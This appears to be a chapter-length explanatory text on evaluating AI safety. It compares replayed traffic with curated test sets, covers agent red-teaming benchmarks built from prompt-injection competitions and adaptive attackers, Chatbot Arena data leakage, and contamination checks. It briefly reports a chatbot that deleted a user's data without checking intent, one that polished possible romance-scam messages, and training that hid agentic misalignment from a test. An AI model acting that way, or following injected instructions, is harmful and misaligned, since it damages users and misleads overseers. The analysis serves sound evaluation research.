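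Sometimes the user's reaction is the only visible sign of a fault. One person asked ambiguously for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT assumed the more destructive meaning without checking which one the user intended. The code looked reasonable until the user reported that it had deleted all their data. The judges also found faults that users seemed not to notice.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This helps reviewers find violations, but most violations are probably in other conversations. If the mood worsens in a share s of all conversations, and violations are twice as common in those, they make up 2s/(1 + s) of the conversations with violations. If s is 5%, that is less than 10%.

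The method is probably weakest for disallowed content, because a user who asks for something forbidden and gets it has no reason to be upset. Sheahan says one such case was caught by luck. ChatGPT had polished a user's increasingly desperate messages asking another person for money, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judges flagged the conversation only because the distress in those messages looked like the user's own.

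The judge also affects what ends up in the collection. Sheahan tested three models as judges on a mixture of real traffic and red-team conversations that deliberately over-represented problem cases. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than o3 without raising more false alarms overall, and o3 did better than o1. A set assembled with an older judge may therefore lack the subtler failures. Williams and colleagues don't say how OpenAI found the failures behind Challenging Prompts.

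### Predicting which way a rate will move

Williams and colleagues compared Challenging Prompts with replay of a uniform sample. They tested nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, for a total of 27 comparisons. A prediction was correct if the test result moved in the same direction as the real rate. The last two rows of the table show results for smaller changes and for all kinds of content except extremism.

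| Changes in the real rate | Challenging Prompts correct | Replay correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| All | 16 of 27 | 20 of 27 |
| Less than 1.5× | 9 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| All except extremism | 16 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

Replay's advantage comes entirely from the large changes, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism. Every model scored 0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Counting these as misses is fair because the developer got no warning. But they show that the extremism prompts no longer detected changes, not that selected prompts generally predict the wrong direction.

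When extremism is excluded, Challenging Prompts got 7 of 10 large changes right and replay got 9. The two methods disagreed on only two changes, both about help with violent crime. That is too few to show that replay is better for the other kinds of content.

The Challenging Prompts scores also moved together surprisingly closely. Excluding extremism, the other eight scores all rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and all fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. In real traffic, four of the eight rates rose and four fell at the first model change, and three rose and five fell at the second. A set of difficult prompts may mostly measure how readily a model goes along with difficult requests, whatever the subject, but two model changes are not enough to be sure.

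### Turning a score into a rate

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts, while its real rate of harassment was 0.063%, more than 300 times lower. To forecast real rates from such scores, Williams and colleagues used the relationship between the two in earlier models. For each kind of content, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales,

ln q = α ln x + β

where x is a model's share of unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts and q is its real rate. They fitted the line to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's score. With only three points to determine two unknowns, one unusual model can tilt the line a long way.

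The forecasts and real rates in this table are per 100,000 replies.

| Content | GPT-5.4's score | Forecast from the score | Forecast from replay | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
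| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Replay came closer in six of the nine rows, with a median error of about 1.5× against 1.9× for Challenging Prompts. The difference in medians is modest, but the forecasts from Challenging Prompts were sometimes badly wrong. They were about 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and at least 30 times too low for extremism.

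Both of those forecasts came from a score of zero, which after Jeffreys smoothing depends only on the number of prompts. The published figures imply a slope α of about 0.8 for non-violent wrongdoing, so a test with twice as many prompts and still no failures would have lowered the forecast for the same model by about another 40%.

For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, the published figures imply that the fitted line had a negative slope, so a worse test score produced a lower forecast. GPT-5.4's score for sexual content rose to 6.7% from GPT-5.2's 3.9%, which correctly suggested that the real rate would rise. The fitted line instead predicted a fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but the real rate rose to 110.2.

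The comparison therefore tests the conversion as well as the prompts. But the prompts still do poorly with a simpler conversion. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the change in score between the two models gives a median error of about 2.2×.

### Why an old failure may not happen again

Because a model's replies vary at random, a test set of past failures can include prompts that failed by chance. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts, each with a 5% chance of a bad reply, and keeps the 50 or so that fail as a test set. If the same model answers those prompts again, each still has a 5% chance of failing, so about two or three will fail. The developer could wrongly conclude that 95% of the problem had been fixed, even though the model had not changed.

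Real prompts differ in how risky they are. If prompt i fails with probability p_i, the expected failure rate when the same model answers the kept prompts again is approximately

Σ p_i² / Σ p_i

Suppose 980 of the 1,000 prompts fail 2% of the time and the other 20 fail 80% of the time. The first run produces about 36 failures, roughly 20 from the low-risk prompts and 16 from the high-risk ones. About 37% of those 36 prompts fail again on a second run. The apparent improvement is smaller than before, but the model still has not changed.

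To fix this, the developer could resample each failed prompt ten more times with the old model and keep only the prompts that fail at least five of those times. In the example, a low-risk prompt has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being kept, and a high-risk one has a 99% chance. Some prompts near the cut-off will still be kept by luck, so the old model should answer the kept prompts once more, and the new model's score should be compared only with this fresh baseline.

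The resampling filter removes nearly all of the low-risk prompts, even though they caused more than half of the failures in the first run. A developer who wants to preserve information about those failures can keep every prompt and record how often each one fails.

Williams and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI re-ran the Challenging Prompts before keeping them. In each category, GPT-5.4 answered at least 79% of them safely. OpenAI may have fixed many old faults, or many of the prompts may have rarely caused failures in the first place.

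Resampling also doesn't make the set fair to the model whose failures went into it. If two models each fail reliably on 20 of 10,000 prompts, but on different ones, they are equally safe overall. Yet on a set made from the first model's failures, the first fails every time and the second never does. Collecting failures from several models reduces this bias, and so does comparing only models that didn't supply any.

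### How 1.8 million attacks became a benchmark

Collections of attacks raise the same problems, since people usually write attacks against a particular model. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic released an early public collection of nearly 39,000 red-team conversations. Attackers have since gained more to target, because agents can be made to take actions as well as write text.

Zou and colleagues built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from a public competition (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models whose names they couldn't see, for a share of $171,800 in prizes.

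The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of success for the attacker. In one, an agent with access to 100 patients' medical records must not reveal one patient's details to another. The scenarios cover four kinds of failure:

- revealing confidential information
- adopting a goal that conflicts with the agent's rules
- producing prohibited content
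- taking a prohibited action with a tool.

Some attacks came directly from the user. In others, known as indirect prompt injections, the attacker planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as a document or a search result. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, which counts user sessions rather than single attempts. The researchers warn that OpenAI's o3 may have an inflated success rate because it was added late.

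Automatic judges decided whether each attempt had succeeded. If success meant a particular action, a program could check the agent's tool calls. Otherwise, three language models read the conversation and decided by majority vote. Some scenarios used both methods. Participants could appeal a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute.

This process corrects only successes that were wrongly marked as failures, because participants don't appeal when they are marked successful. When the researchers read some of the submissions, they found false successes. In some, the participant's own message already contained the forbidden content in disguise. In others, the agent broke a rule unknowingly, although the scenario required a deliberate violation.

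To build the benchmark, Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge, then sampled up to five for each combination of scenario and model. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, that allows at most 4,840 attacks, and the benchmark contains 4,700. Nearly every combination therefore reached the limit of five, even for the most resistant models. As a result, the benchmark contains about as many attacks that succeeded against resistant models as against weak ones, unlike the competition.

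The paper describes no step for removing duplicates, even though the prizes rewarded the number of successes and so gave participants a reason to reuse an attack that worked. When the researchers compared the texts of successful attacks, they found clusters of near-copies used across at least five scenarios and two models. If the 4,700 attacks were 470 groups of ten that succeed or fail together, they would carry only as much information as 470 separate attacks. The margin of error would then be about three times as wide as one calculated from the raw count. A developer could also greatly improve the score by blocking a few popular attacks.

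### Attacks that work on other models

An attack that works only on the model it was written for is little use for testing another. Zou and colleagues therefore tried the attacks written for each model on the others. They kept each stored conversation up to the attacker's last message and let the new model continue from there, much as in replay. Attacks worked best on the models they were written for. Those that worked on resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

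On the benchmark, a single attack per scenario caused failures in 20% to 60% of scenarios across 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios.

Attack success rates fell quickly afterwards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In June 2026, Anthropic reported rates of 0.1% with one attempt and 4.8% with a hundred for Claude Mythos 5. The figures may not be directly comparable, because Anthropic's cover only indirect attacks, in 19 scenarios, and the earlier ones may have included direct attacks.

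A single-attempt success rate can't be converted into a rate for attackers who keep trying. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%, which suggests that the model was easy to attack in some scenarios and very hard in others.

Most developers did not publish enough to make that distinction. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026, and only Anthropic's showed how the success rate grew with repeated attempts.

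By then, ART could hardly distinguish between successive Claude models. Anthropic announced in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it would switch to a new test, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The benchmark follows a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and UK government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. After duplicates were removed, these attacks were chosen because they worked on several models.

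In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker given 15 attempts on this benchmark had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so this difference didn't favour Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable with the rest because participants in the competition had attacked that model directly, like the first model in the example of the two equally safe models.

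### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack doesn't change when the model refuses. If a model resists 49 of 50 known attacks, one chosen at random has a 2% success rate, but someone who tries all 50 will always get through. Attackers can also invent new ones. Developers learn from the known attacks and may use them in safety training, so the score on an old set can improve faster than resistance to new attacks.

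Anthropic warns that fixed test sets can give a false sense of security, and it also runs tests in which attackers refine their methods against models. For coding agents, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. For browser agents, it uses attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 simulated environments. The table compares five Claude models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards. The first two columns give the chance of at least one success within the stated number of attempts, and the last two give the share of single attempts that succeeded.

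| Model | ART, 100 attempts | New benchmark, 15 attempts | Shade, coding | Red-teamers, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 6.1% | not given | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9.6% | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | not given | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.70% |

On ART, Mythos 5 looked slightly safer than Mythos Preview, but browser attacks succeeded five times as often against Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on the new benchmark, but browser attacks succeeded about 34 times as often against Opus 4.8. A developer who relied on the fixed tests would have missed both differences.

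Not all of this is due to adaptation, because the tests also involve different tasks. The new benchmark's results can be checked against a bug bounty that Anthropic held with Gray Swan, in which human attackers competed to break several models in 11 new scenarios, none of them in the browser category. The attack success rate was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and 3.08% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark had also put the two Claude models close together and GPT-5.5 well behind, at 20.8%. Its fixed attacks therefore seem to rank models reasonably well on similar tasks, but they didn't reveal Opus 4.8's weakness in the browser.

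Adaptive tests can understate the risk from some attackers and overstate it from others. Anthropic trains Shade on earlier models before using it on new ones, so it may miss a weakness that only a new model has. But Shade also practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and are easier to detect when they make repeated attempts.

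With Anthropic's strongest protections switched on, none of the browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across ten attempts in each of the 129 environments. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. The result also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

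A test set can also store programs that generate attacks, instead of the attacks themselves. For *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), participants in a competition submitted 21 programs that attack an agent over several turns and 20 that defend one. All ran on the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, and a basic attacker faced a basic defender 50 times in each. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine. Such a test can be repeated on a new model, and the attacks will change in response to its replies. The attacking programs will still become less effective as defenders learn how they work.

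### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed sets are well suited to regression testing, which checks whether a change to a model has brought back an old fault or created a new one. Because the old and new versions answer the same prompts, differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 stored prompts and the new one fails on 35. If both fail on 15 of the same prompts, the new version has fixed 5 failures and added 20. The net increase of 15 has a standard error of about √(5 + 20) = 5, so it is unlikely to be chance. If each version had answered a different 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 7.4 and the evidence much weaker.

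These test sets also make it practical to test for rare harms. If a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, replaying 200,000 conversations produces about ten cases. A set of 500 prompts that each trigger the failure 5% of the time produces about 25 cases with 1/400 as many replies. For severe harms, even one confirmed case is important. If an agent discloses a patient's records under attack, the fault is worth fixing however rare the attack is in real traffic.

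Both uses depend on some models still failing some of the prompts, which was not true of OpenAI's extremism prompts. A developer can keep a set useful by regularly adding new failures from traffic and new attacks, and keeping the old items as a separate set so that scores remain comparable over time.

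## When the same conversations feed the test and the training data: Chatbot Arena

Fixed test sets become less useful as developers learn from them, so an evaluator may prefer a constant supply of new prompts. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers, provides such a supply. But the developers who compete there also receive many of the prompts, and visitors often repeat questions from the month before.

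### How Arena collects prompts and votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors type any prompt and see answers from two anonymous models side by side. Before using the site, visitors must accept terms that let the operators publish their conversations. They can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. The site began collecting data in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024.

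The operators rank the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a score ξ. The probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. The operators choose the scores that best fit all the votes, which lets them compare two models that were never paired, through opponents they share.

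A model gains on Arena by writing replies that voters like. There is no answer key to leak, but a developer who knows what people ask can still prepare for the test.

### Turning the traffic into Arena-Hard

A new model needs thousands of votes for a stable ranking, and collecting them takes too long for a developer who wants to test every version. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with BenchBuilder, a pipeline that turns chat logs into an automatic test. The pipeline produced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts.

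"From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks" started with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations. An embedding model converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar prompts into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for every quality it showed out of seven: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.

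The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five. This left more than 500 topics. They picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each. The resulting 500 prompts are mostly technical problems, so they can't show how well a model handles Arena's ordinary traffic.

The selection makes a small test much better at ranking models. Li and colleagues also ran the pipeline on WildChat and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The ranking from the selected prompts had a 91.5% correlation with Arena's human ranking, compared with 45.5% for the random prompts.

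A judge model grades each answer by comparing it with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It does this twice for each prompt, with the order of the two answers swapped, because judges can favour whichever comes first. Testing a model takes 1,000 judgements and costs about $20. Li and colleagues report a correlation of up to 98.6% with Arena's human ranking, and 93.2% in a comparison of 20 leading models.

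A fixed test can leak into training data, and one proposed remedy is to rebuild it often. Scoring 200,000 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo costs only about $500. But if the new version is built from Arena traffic, a developer who has received that traffic will already have its prompts.

### Who receives the prompts

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much Arena data each developer had received, using records of about 2 million battles (comparisons of two models) and 243 models. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

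A developer that hosts its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena's operators for a sample. The policy at the time limited that sample to 20% of the data involving the developer's models.

OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

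These seem to be shares of model appearances, since they add up to 100% across all types of model even though every battle sends the same prompt to two models. A developer with 20.4% of appearances could therefore have seen up to 40.8% of the prompts, if its models never faced each other.

The shares depend on how often the site shows each model and how many models a developer enters. Individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. Developers could also test unreleased versions under code names, and Meta tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. When Cohere went from one such version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

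### How often prompts come back

Singh and colleagues measured repetition in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month eliminated an average of 20.14% of the prompts, and 26.5% in March 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. The share rose to 9% when they also counted prompts with very similar embeddings.

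These figures probably underestimate repetition across the whole site. A prompt that users submitted in both months counts as a repeat only if a Cohere model received it both times, and Cohere saw only part of the traffic. The share of January's prompts that had already appeared in December could be higher or lower than 7.3%, because users can resubmit one old prompt many times.

Even without exact repeats, recent prompts show what next month's questions will be like. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of traffic in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A developer with recent data could see that change and train more on Russian.

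### What training on Arena data did to the score

Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of fine-tuning, but with a different share of examples from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. The table shows how often each copy beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4o, and its accuracy on MMLU, an unrelated multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

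| Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. The researchers see this as evidence that the gain is specific to Arena. They expect a large developer could gain more, because it has more data and would tune the training, which the researchers did not do.

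Repeated prompts alone are unlikely to explain the result. Even if the 70% model had won on every leaked prompt and gained nothing on the rest, the leaked share of Arena-Hard would have to be

(49.9 − 23.5) / (100 − 23.5) ≈ 35%

That is far above the 7% to 9% that recurred from month to month, although nobody measured the recurrence rate for Arena-Hard. More likely, the model learned to answer the kinds of questions Arena users ask, in a style the judge prefers. Removing exact copies from the training data would not prevent this.

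The MMLU result is weaker evidence that the improvement is limited to Arena, because a model can get better at answering open-ended requests without getting better at multiple-choice questions. An open-ended test built from another site's traffic would have been a fairer comparison.

### The operators' reply and the later rules

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, objected that the 112% gain came from a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a model judge, with no human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard. Arena-Hard's close correlation with the human ranking suggests that some of the gain would carry over. But that correlation was measured on models that weren't all tuned for Arena-Hard, and it could weaken if they were.

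Arena also put the share of open models at 40.9%, not the paper's 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since adding the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models gives 38.6%.

The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises scores. A developer that enters several versions and publishes only the best score benefits from lucky votes. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that this could add as much as 100 points. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

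In a real test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. As Arena pointed out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the higher score still creates a bias. With a margin of about 21 points either way, the better of two identical entries will score about 6 points too high on average. New votes after release remove this bias because they don't depend on luck in the earlier votes.

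Arena has since adopted rules based on that principle. Under the policy it published in May 2025, when the site was called LMArena, a score stayed provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once (LMArena, 2025). Arena also promised to list retired models and publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, though not all the prompts. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026), the policy as of April 30, 2026, treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still test several versions and withdraw them.

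A model trained on Arena data can keep its advantage even when the votes are new, because voters may repeat old prompts and still prefer the same style. The 2026 policy lets Arena share conversations with the developers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models", and it doesn't require developers to keep those conversations out of training.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) reports the operators' argument that access to Arena data is good because it helps developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people. The paper proposes giving all the data to everyone. This would remove the unfair advantage of developers who receive more, but every developer could then train for Arena, so a high score would be weaker evidence of quality elsewhere.

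### The same risk in private logs and red-team probes

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation could have a similar overlap, because the permission that lets the company replay users' conversations can also let it train on them. Williams and colleagues report no check for overlap between the replayed conversations and the candidate models' training data, and they don't list it as a limitation. OpenAI's plain-language account doesn't mention a check either, so outsiders can't tell whether the company keeps the two sets apart.

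If GPT-5.4 had learned to handle some of the replayed conversations during training, the forecasts would probably have been too low. The published results limit how large this effect could be. GPT-5.4's own conversations with users took place after its training, so they could not have been in its training data, apart from repeated prompts. When GPT-5.4 replayed these conversations and the older GPT-5.2 ones, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That difference includes any effect of training on the older conversations, although changes in what users asked could have hidden some of it.

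Developers often reuse red-team probes too, because they should fix the weakness that a successful attack reveals. The score on that attack then shows only whether the fix worked. In an account of its work with the US and UK government institutes, OpenAI describes "improving and measuring" its monitoring system against a set of universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found.

Training on similar scenarios can make a test misleading even if none of its items leak. In May 2026, Anthropic described training a model to act well in ethical dilemmas like those in its test of agentic misalignment, which is harmful behaviour by a model acting as an agent. The model misbehaved less on that test but did no better on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Other training, such as on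 stories about AI systems that behave admirably, also improved behaviour in different situations.

### Assigning users and periods before building the sets

A developer can prevent much of the overlap by deciding which users, time periods and attack families belong to the test before building either set. Splitting individual conversations at random doesn't prevent this overlap. Suppose a shop owner pastes the same request for a product description into ten conversations, and the developer puts a random 10% of all conversations in the test and the rest in training. The chance that at least one copy lands in the test is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and if one does, the training set almost certainly contains another.

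Removing duplicates from Arena's traffic eliminated about 20% of a month's prompts. With that much duplication, between 20% and 36% of the test prompts in such a split would have a copy in the training data. The share is highest if the duplicates come in pairs and lowest if a few prompts account for most of the duplicates.

If the developer assigns whole users instead, all ten of the shop owner's conversations go to the same side. This also keeps a prompt together with the slightly edited versions that people write when they dislike an answer. The assignment has to be permanent, or a user in this year's test could be in next year's training data. Assigning by user works less well on sites without accounts, where one person may look like several users.

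Assigning by user doesn't catch text that many different people paste, such as WildChat's most common jailbreak.

Splitting by time means testing only on conversations that took place after the developer finished collecting the training data. The training data then can't contain the test conversations or later web pages that discuss them. Old prompts that users submit again can still appear in both the training data and the test, as the repeats between December and January on Arena show. For replay, this split also requires a long enough gap between the end of data collection and release to gather a sample. A developer that keeps training on the newest conversations until release has no such gap.

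### Holding out whole families of attacks

Attacks often share a template, so splitting them at random into training and test sets can be especially misleading. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested an attack classifier. With a random split, its accuracy was 100%, but 70.1% of the test rows began with the same 50 characters as a training row. When the researchers withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Some of that drop may be because the withheld types were harder to detect.

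Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar gap when holding out whole datasets. AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on held-back parts of the same 18 datasets than on datasets the detector had never seen. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the source.

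Performance doesn't always fall on unseen attack families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld each of four families from training in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average. But all four families are attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, so they may be more alike than their separate names suggest.

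A developer also has to decide what counts as a family, because an attack combines a harmful request with a technique for getting it past the model. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of attacks that share one underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix added to it. The researchers built a new set with 850 different requests to see whether their detectors worked on other requests. Testing whether a defence works on both new subjects and new techniques requires holding out both requests and techniques from training.

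### Near-duplicates and outside providers

After splitting the data, the developer still has to search for near-duplicates between the training and test sets, since the same text can appear under different users, months and attack families. It can remove a match from either set if the test measures capability, but should remove it from training if the test estimates prevalence. Common prompts are a real part of traffic, so deleting them from the test would make the sample less representative.

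None of these splits helps if the test reaches another developer's training data. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API has to send the prompts to that developer. Using a developer's API to build the test carries the same risk. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's embedding model and GPT-4-Turbo to sort the prompts for Arena-Hard, so OpenAI's systems processed them before the test was finished.

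An evaluator can ask each provider to agree in writing not to store the prompts or train on them. The agreement should also cover indirect uses. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can benefit from Arena data without training on it directly, for instance by writing synthetic examples that resemble it or by changing how much training data comes from each source. The evaluator may have no way to find out if a provider breaks the agreement, so it is safer to hold back some items and compare the model's results on them with its results on items the provider has already received. Open-weight models avoid the problem if the evaluator runs them on its own computers, because the prompts never leave those computers. The evaluator can choose a judge model that runs there too.

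## Searching the training data for test items: Claude Opus 4.5 and K2-Horizon

Developers can keep their own training and evaluation logs separate by assigning users and periods in advance, but most training text comes from web pages and public datasets that nobody split this way. Developers therefore search this text for test items and remove what matches. Anthropic has published its rules for Claude Opus 4.5, along with an example of what the rules missed. A university team has published its rules and match counts for the K2-Horizon models.

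### How n-gram matching works

Suppose a test contains this invented question: "A train leaves Bristol at nine and travels at sixty miles per hour. How far has it gone by noon?"

The program first normalises the text, usually by lowercasing it and removing punctuation, so that trivial differences in format don't matter. That leaves 20 words. The program then lists the question's n-grams, or runs of n words. A text of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams, so this question has sixteen 5-grams, thirteen 8-grams and eight 13-grams. The program puts the n-grams from all the test items into an index, a table for looking up which items contain a given n-gram.

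Next, the program reads each training document once and looks up its runs in the index, which is much faster than comparing every document with every item. It scores each match, for example by the share of the item's runs that the document contains. If the score passes a threshold, the developer removes the document from the training data or flags the item in the test.

The table shows how many of the question's runs appear in four possible training texts. The last text is a different question: "A bus leaves Leeds at ten and travels at sixty miles per hour. How long does it take to reach York?"

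| Training text | 5-grams found | 8-grams found | 13-grams found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 16 of 16 | 13 of 13 | 8 of 8 |
| Copy with "moves" for "travels" | 11 (69%) | 5 (38%) | 0 |
| Copy with "goes at 60 mph" for "travels at sixty miles per hour" | 6 (38%) | 0 | 0 |
| The bus question | 4 (25%) | 1 (8%) | 0 |

A changed word breaks every run that includes it. All eight 13-grams include "travels", so changing that one word hides the copy from a 13-gram search, and rewording one phrase hides it from an 8-gram search too. The 5-gram search still finds both edited copies, but if one shared run is enough for removal, it also removes the harmless bus question. A 30% threshold would separate the copies from the bus question here, though a slightly more reworded copy would fall below it.

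Giving more weight to rare runs widens the gap. Suppose the four runs shared with the bus question each have a weight of 1, because phrases like "at sixty miles per hour" are common, and the other twelve each have a weight of 4. The bus question's score falls from 25% to 8%, while the score of the copy with the reworded phrase rises from 38% to 46%.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, use rarity-weighted 5-grams to check the data for a small model from the car maker Xpeng. They combine the overlap with the question and the overlap with the answer:

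score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

An item counts as contaminated if its score is at least 0.8 or its answer overlap alone is at least 0.5. Borderline cases get a separate review. A perfect copy of the question without its answer scores 0.75, so it isn't flagged automatically.

### From GPT-3's check to current rules

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and set the pattern for many later contamination checks. They searched the training data for overlap with their tests and tried to remove it before training, but a bug left some of the detected overlap in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead made a clean version of each test by dropping roughly every example that shared a 13-gram with the training data, then examined how the scores changed. They expected contamination to be frequent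 but its effects to be smaller than people feared.

Developers still use 13-grams, often with a rule that one shared 13-gram is enough to remove a file. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a collection of industrial source code, applied this rule to 404,720 files and removed 907. One test solution, which contained a generic way of splitting a list in PHP, accounted for 380 of the removals. Most of the 907 files were probably not copies of test solutions, but catching more of the real copies is worth losing 0.22% of the data.

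Some pipelines are designed to ignore stock phrases. The one in *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) removes a document only if the matching run occurs fewer than 10 times in the corpus. But a test question that many websites have copied may also occur 10 or more times, and the rule would then leave every copy in place.

Short test items are also hard to check. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving model, requires a formal statement to have at least 20 tokens and 80 characters before most matches are confirmed automatically. A minimum length like this prevents false matches, but it would exclude many short prompts in tests built from chat traffic.

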